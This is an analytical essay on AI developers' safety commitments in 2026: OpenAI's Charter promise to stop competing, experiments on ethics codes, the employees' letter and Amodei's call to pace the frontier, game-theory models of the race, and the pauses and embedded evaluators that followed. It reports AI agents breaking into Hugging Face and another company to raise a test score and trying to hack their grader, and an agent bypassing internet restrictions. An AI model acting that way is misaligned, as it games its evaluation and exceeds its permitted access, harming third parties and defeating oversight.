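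Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical. Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish report in *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical* that he acknowledged companies like his need moral guidance. His remark was gracious but didn't commit Anthropic to anything. Still, the Church doesn't depend on AI companies for money or computing power, so its advice is more independent than most of the advice they get.

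### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter of 2018 contains the most specific promise of these texts. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

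The promise does not specify who decides whether its condition is met, so OpenAI, presumably through its board, would have to judge whether the other project shared its values, whether it was careful enough, how likely it was to succeed, and whether it was ahead. OpenAI could get out of the promise by answering any one of these unfavourably. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Someone who believed this, trusted Anthropic and expected it to win might have thought the condition was met, but OpenAI could reply that it was closer to AGI itself.

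The promise to stop is also weakest when a race is close. Suppose two careful companies each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and each thinks it is slightly ahead. The clause would not require either to stop, even though both have more reason to skip tests than if one were far behind.

OpenAI seems never to have invoked the clause. It may have come closest in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and, according to press reports, approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic. The board said it had lost confidence in Altman's candour and didn't cite the Charter. Amodei declined, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. So even if a future board decided that the clause applied, it might not be able to make the company stop.

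Since then, OpenAI has weakened the protections around the promise. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had cited the clause and the cap on investors' returns as ways of giving the company the right incentives. In October 2025, the company restructured and replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that the company's tax filing for 2024 also dropped a statement that it would build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The nonprofit still controls the business, but *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, counts only two people on the nonprofit's 11-member board who aren't also on the board of the business. One of them, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. The other nine would be deciding whether a business whose board they sit on should help a competitor.

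In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles that left out the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. This is broader than the old promise in one respect, because any serious safety or social problem could lead to such a period. But Altman names no trigger and doesn't say that OpenAI would stop competing. He also writes that the company will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but he doesn't mention the old promise.

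Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. That may be too strong, because the Charter, which contains the promise to step aside, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But in the same month OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles, which don't include that promise. Later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", while also proposing shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

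OpenAI could make a respectable case for dropping the promise. Helping one project win might give it enormous power, which Altman now says he wants to prevent by spreading AI widely. Competition law might also forbid an agreement between two of the industry's largest companies. And OpenAI made the promise on the assumption that one project would pull clearly ahead, whereas several companies now release similar models within months of one another. These would be good reasons to replace the promise with an agreement that covers every developer. But Altman gave none of these reasons in April, and only two months earlier Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause.

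### Do codes change what developers do?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM Code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was built on the ACM Code, and saw a short version of the Code with a link to the full text. Participants then responded to 11 short stories based on real dilemmas, such as whether to report a problem or how much user data to collect. For each story, they could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure.

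The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the 11 stories. In one story, a developer could take the company's data home on a personal drive or stay late at the office. Of the professionals, 84% chose staying late, whether they had seen the code (41 of 49) or not (47 of 56).

The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the study measured what the ACM's text adds to a general reminder to be ethical. In the story about reporting a problem, 71% of professionals with the code and 59% without it chose the same action. A gap that size can easily arise by chance in groups of about 50, but it could also be real. Participants also only said what they would do in hypothetical situations, where their choices had no consequences for them. Murphy-Hill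 rightly said only that the team was "unable to find any effect" (NC State, 2018).

Earlier experiments, mostly in business, had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six that found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no effect. They also describe a study of computer abuse, such as breaking into systems, in which codes had little effect and people's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. That fits Bandura's account of how people excuse themselves.

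In a much larger experiment from 2024, Zickfeld and colleagues had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they could keep more money by lying about their income for tax. Some of them first took one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths improved compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. So an oath can change behaviour when money is involved, but the wording matters. The players also knew which answer was honest, whereas an engineer who promises to benefit humanity may not know whether starting a training run would break her promise.

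Examples may work better than rules. One of McNamara's stories resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal, and none of them said they would write such software. The other students were significantly more willing to write it. Knowing about the scandal may have made the nineteen more careful, though students who follow the news may also differ in other ways. Researchers could easily test this by telling half of a group about the scandal first.

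Competition may lead developers to break even a code that improves individual decisions. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, argues that incentives sometimes overwhelm moral constraints. It claims that Microsoft broke most of its six principles for responsible AI once competition intensified, but doesn't list the violations. It also quotes an employee of an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50% and explained that, in the meantime, he had "a nice house and car". That estimate already gave him a much stronger reason to stop than anything in the ACM Code.

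### What codes do for dissenters

A code might help an employee who objects to a task even if it doesn't change ordinary decisions. McNamara and colleagues note that it can give employees a reason to decline unethical work. It is easier to tell a manager that a task breaks the profession's rules than to say that it goes against your conscience.

In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California fired three engineers who had warned that its automatic train controls were unsafe. A few months later a train ran off the end of the line and injured several people. When the engineers sued, their professional society, the IEEE, told the court that an engineer's duty to protect the public should count as part of the employment contract. The case was settled before the court ruled on that argument. Although the society's code didn't save the engineers' jobs, it gave other engineers a reason to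 support them.

A strong code can also weaken the excuse that someone else will do the work. The American Medical Association forbids doctors to take part in executions. A judge had required an anaesthetist to be present at the execution of Michael Morales, which California had planned for February 2006. The two who had agreed to attend withdrew on ethical grounds, and the state called off the execution because it couldn't find replacements in time. California has not executed anyone since, though mainly because of later lawsuits and political decisions. If George, Bernard Williams's chemist, had belonged to a profession with such a code, the older man would have been less sure that another young chemist would take the job.

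AI developers have no profession of that kind. Of the 105 developers in McNamara's study, only 39 knew that the ACM had a code. If an engineer refuses to start training a model because of the code's principle 2.6, the manager can probably find another engineer who has never heard of it.

Codes also let the public hold companies to what they promised, as long as people can still read the old versions. Because OpenAI had put its promise in writing, a reporter could compare it with the 2026 principles and notice what was missing.

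## The 2026 calls by developers to slow down

Under its old charter, OpenAI would have stopped competing only if a careful rival was close to building AGI. In 2026 no company was clearly that far ahead, and people at several companies began asking for a way to slow down together.

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that no single company should decide the pace. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also hacked at least one other company, all to get a better test score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, AI workers published an open letter.

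### The employees' letter

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), soon had 1,171 signatures, and it had 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) mentioned it on his blog. All the signatories worked at frontier AI companies. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, so some of the people asking for a way to slow AI development were also leading it.

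The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They said the world might need to "buy time", but each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down at once. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

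Signing the open letter did not commit anyone to slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a statement in which OpenAI, as a company, supported the idea but placed the need for it "at some point in the future".

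So the letter was easy to sign, but it was still worth writing, because a reliable way to check what other countries are training could take years to develop. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that the others know it too. An executive who privately wants to slow down can do little if she thinks she is the only one.

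### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), he had thought in January that slowing AI down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he now wants to slow down.

The first is that AI has been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because companies use it to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

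He proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, bearing in mind how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

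Anthropic committed to the first step alone. That step slows a company down the least of the three, since evaluators can watch a model train at full speed. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and evaluators to confirm that they have. He says this pacing doesn't mean halting training.

He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He writes that studying the dangers of those early models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to hurry until AGI is possible and then pause. But governments could have spent the three years since 2023 on the inspection methods and agreements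 that the employees' letter now asks for.

Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026)). Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg was more doubtful, implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026)). His answer would be enough if every company could be careful whatever its rivals did, but the letter's signatories deny that.

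Governments were less welcoming. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### Two descriptions of the race

Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, developers A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. The first number in each box is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

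| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 1 each, though they would each get 3 if both slowed. Exchanging promises wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking its promise.

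These numbers leave out the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose that risk makes each developer worse off by 2 on average if either one races. We then subtract 2 from every number except those in the box where both slow down.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Now A does better by matching B, whether B slows (3 against 2) or races (−1 against −2). This is an assurance game, in which each player would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. A should slow down if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. If the danger lowered each player's payoff by 10 instead of 2, the threshold would be 10%. If the danger lowers payoffs by *D*, slowing is better when the chance that B slows is above 1/*D*. Developers who think AI is extremely dangerous should therefore need very little assurance that others will slow down before they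 do so themselves.

They do need some. If A is certain that B will race, A faces the same catastrophe whether or not it races too, so the size of the danger makes no difference to its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which developers are just as ready to deploy AGI however bad the disaster would be. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that waits can preserve the peace as long as it can retaliate.

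Real races also involve more than two developers. If A has three serious rivals and each is 80% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is only about 51%.

Developers' beliefs about winning partly determine which game they are playing. If the winner would control superintelligence, being the only one to race could be the best outcome, as Trump's remark implies. If nobody could control it, winning is much less valuable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which is about countries rather than developers, cites researchers who think the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game, because racing makes war and loss of control more likely for everyone.

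The two sides may also see the race differently. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model in which the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. Amodei's plan seems to assume that China would sprint, since he wants to restrict its access to advanced chips. In the model, however, the problem ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

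It is hard to tell from developers' statements which game they are in. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma also gains by persuading rivals to slow down, so it has a reason to claim that it would slow down too.

Amodei's position is also hard to classify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason would no longer apply if everyone paused, so he would probably slow down with his rivals but not stop with them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everybody.

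### When a developer should slow down alone

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer can't end the race by slowing down alone, but it has a strong reason to support a law that penalises racing. In the first table, a fine of 2 for racing would make slowing the better choice whatever the other developer did. The fine deters racing more than a danger of the same size would, because only the developer that races pays it.

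In an assurance game, a developer's duty to slow down depends on what others are likely to do, but it has a duty to reassure them either way. A developer that says it would slow down if others did should announce its terms and let outsiders check whether it is keeping to them. It can also be the first to take small steps that would do it little harm even if nobody followed.

Developers can't easily show others that they have slowed down. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries couldn't detect from a distance. Likewise, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. This is a good argument for putting evaluators inside the companies.

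Some of a developer's duties don't depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI had failed to contain them, and OpenAI could prevent a repeat on its own. A developer whose systems have caused harm should pause even if its rivals don't.

The numbers in the tables also measure what is good for the developers, which may not be what is right. If one company's withdrawal lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, the company might lose more than it gained, but its withdrawal would save 80 million lives on average. A company that gave outsiders' lives their proper weight would therefore have to withdraw even in a prisoner's dilemma, unless it could show that a careful company's departure would make things worse, as the participation argument claims.

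Companies that want to slow down together face a legal problem too. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a plan among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which American antitrust law may forbid. According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Amodei asked for a waiver so that rivals could discuss joint limits. But antitrust law doesn't stop a company from pausing by itself.

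### Conscience, fear or advantage

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* grants that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions but argues that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic from start-ups that can't afford to comply.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can lead to a race to the bottom, but objects that Amodei's company is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei is "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO" (the company's first public sale of shares). Karpf is right to count the sale against Amodei, because it brought in money for growth and new owners who will expect more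 growth, although delaying it wouldn't have directly made any model safer.

There is also evidence that the developers were afraid. Axios reported that Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Amodei changed his mind about slowing down between January and September, and cites the same attack. They may have been afraid for the public, for their companies, or for both.

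The best evidence that Amodei is acting from conscience is his November essay. It opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules, and says that complying with regulations shouldn't protect AI companies from being sued. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would be unlikely to take either position. He could still expect new rules to hurt smaller rivals more than Anthropic, but his positions would also expose Anthropic to stricter rules and lawsuits.

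Since these motives can coexist, it is more useful to ask what each would lead a company to do. A company seeking an advantage would slow down only when it was ahead, and would try to control what evaluators published. A frightened company would pause after an accident and resume once it had fixed the fault. A conscientious company would slow down even when nothing had gone wrong and it stood to lose money.

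### Pauses and promises since the summer

OpenAI paused some of its training before Amodei's essay and without having promised to. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links this pause to an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access.

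Both pauses followed security failures, so fear is enough to explain them, but they were still real pauses. In November OpenAI said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though it gave neither a figure nor an end date. It also complained of having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards, as a player in an assurance game would. It decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, so that others can follow its progress.

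Anthropic's pause came later and was not prompted by an accident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company was delaying pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, for its next flagship by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said the company wanted a higher standard of safety than it then had. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued.

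Anthropic's delay looks more like an act of conscience than OpenAI's pauses do, but Anthropic may have waited until it had secured its funding. It announced the delay eleven days after its share sale on 19 November, which raised $81.3 billion according to UA.News. A defender could answer that the sale was already over, so Anthropic wasn't using the delay to promote its shares.

The delay is also small compared with the company's recent acceleration. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year before (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). At double speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress over the following year as it would have made in about 1.8 years at its earlier pace.

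METR's comparison covers a whole year, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic slowed down after September. The company deserves some credit for letting METR publish an awkward finding two weeks before the share sale, though investors may have seen it as good news. Anthropic redacted much of the report, and one of its co-founders said this was partly to avoid showing others how to go faster.

Anthropic has kept its promise on evaluators fairly well. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have, but can't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings,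 but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, as a company seeking an advantage would.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic admits pooled or government funding would be better. The American Conservative puts the payment at $1 billion over five years, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least that much in building up the field. Either way, Accenture has a large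 stake in staying on good terms with the company it evaluates.

OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they lack employee-like access, because each one receives only what its evaluation needs. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. The team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

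Karpf doubts that such arrangements can do much unless the law backs them. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank. If METR found that Anthropic was being reckless, it could only tell people. By November Amodei also wanted legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

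He has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. That decision will be a better test of his motives than the first six weeks, especially if a rival has released a stronger model by then.
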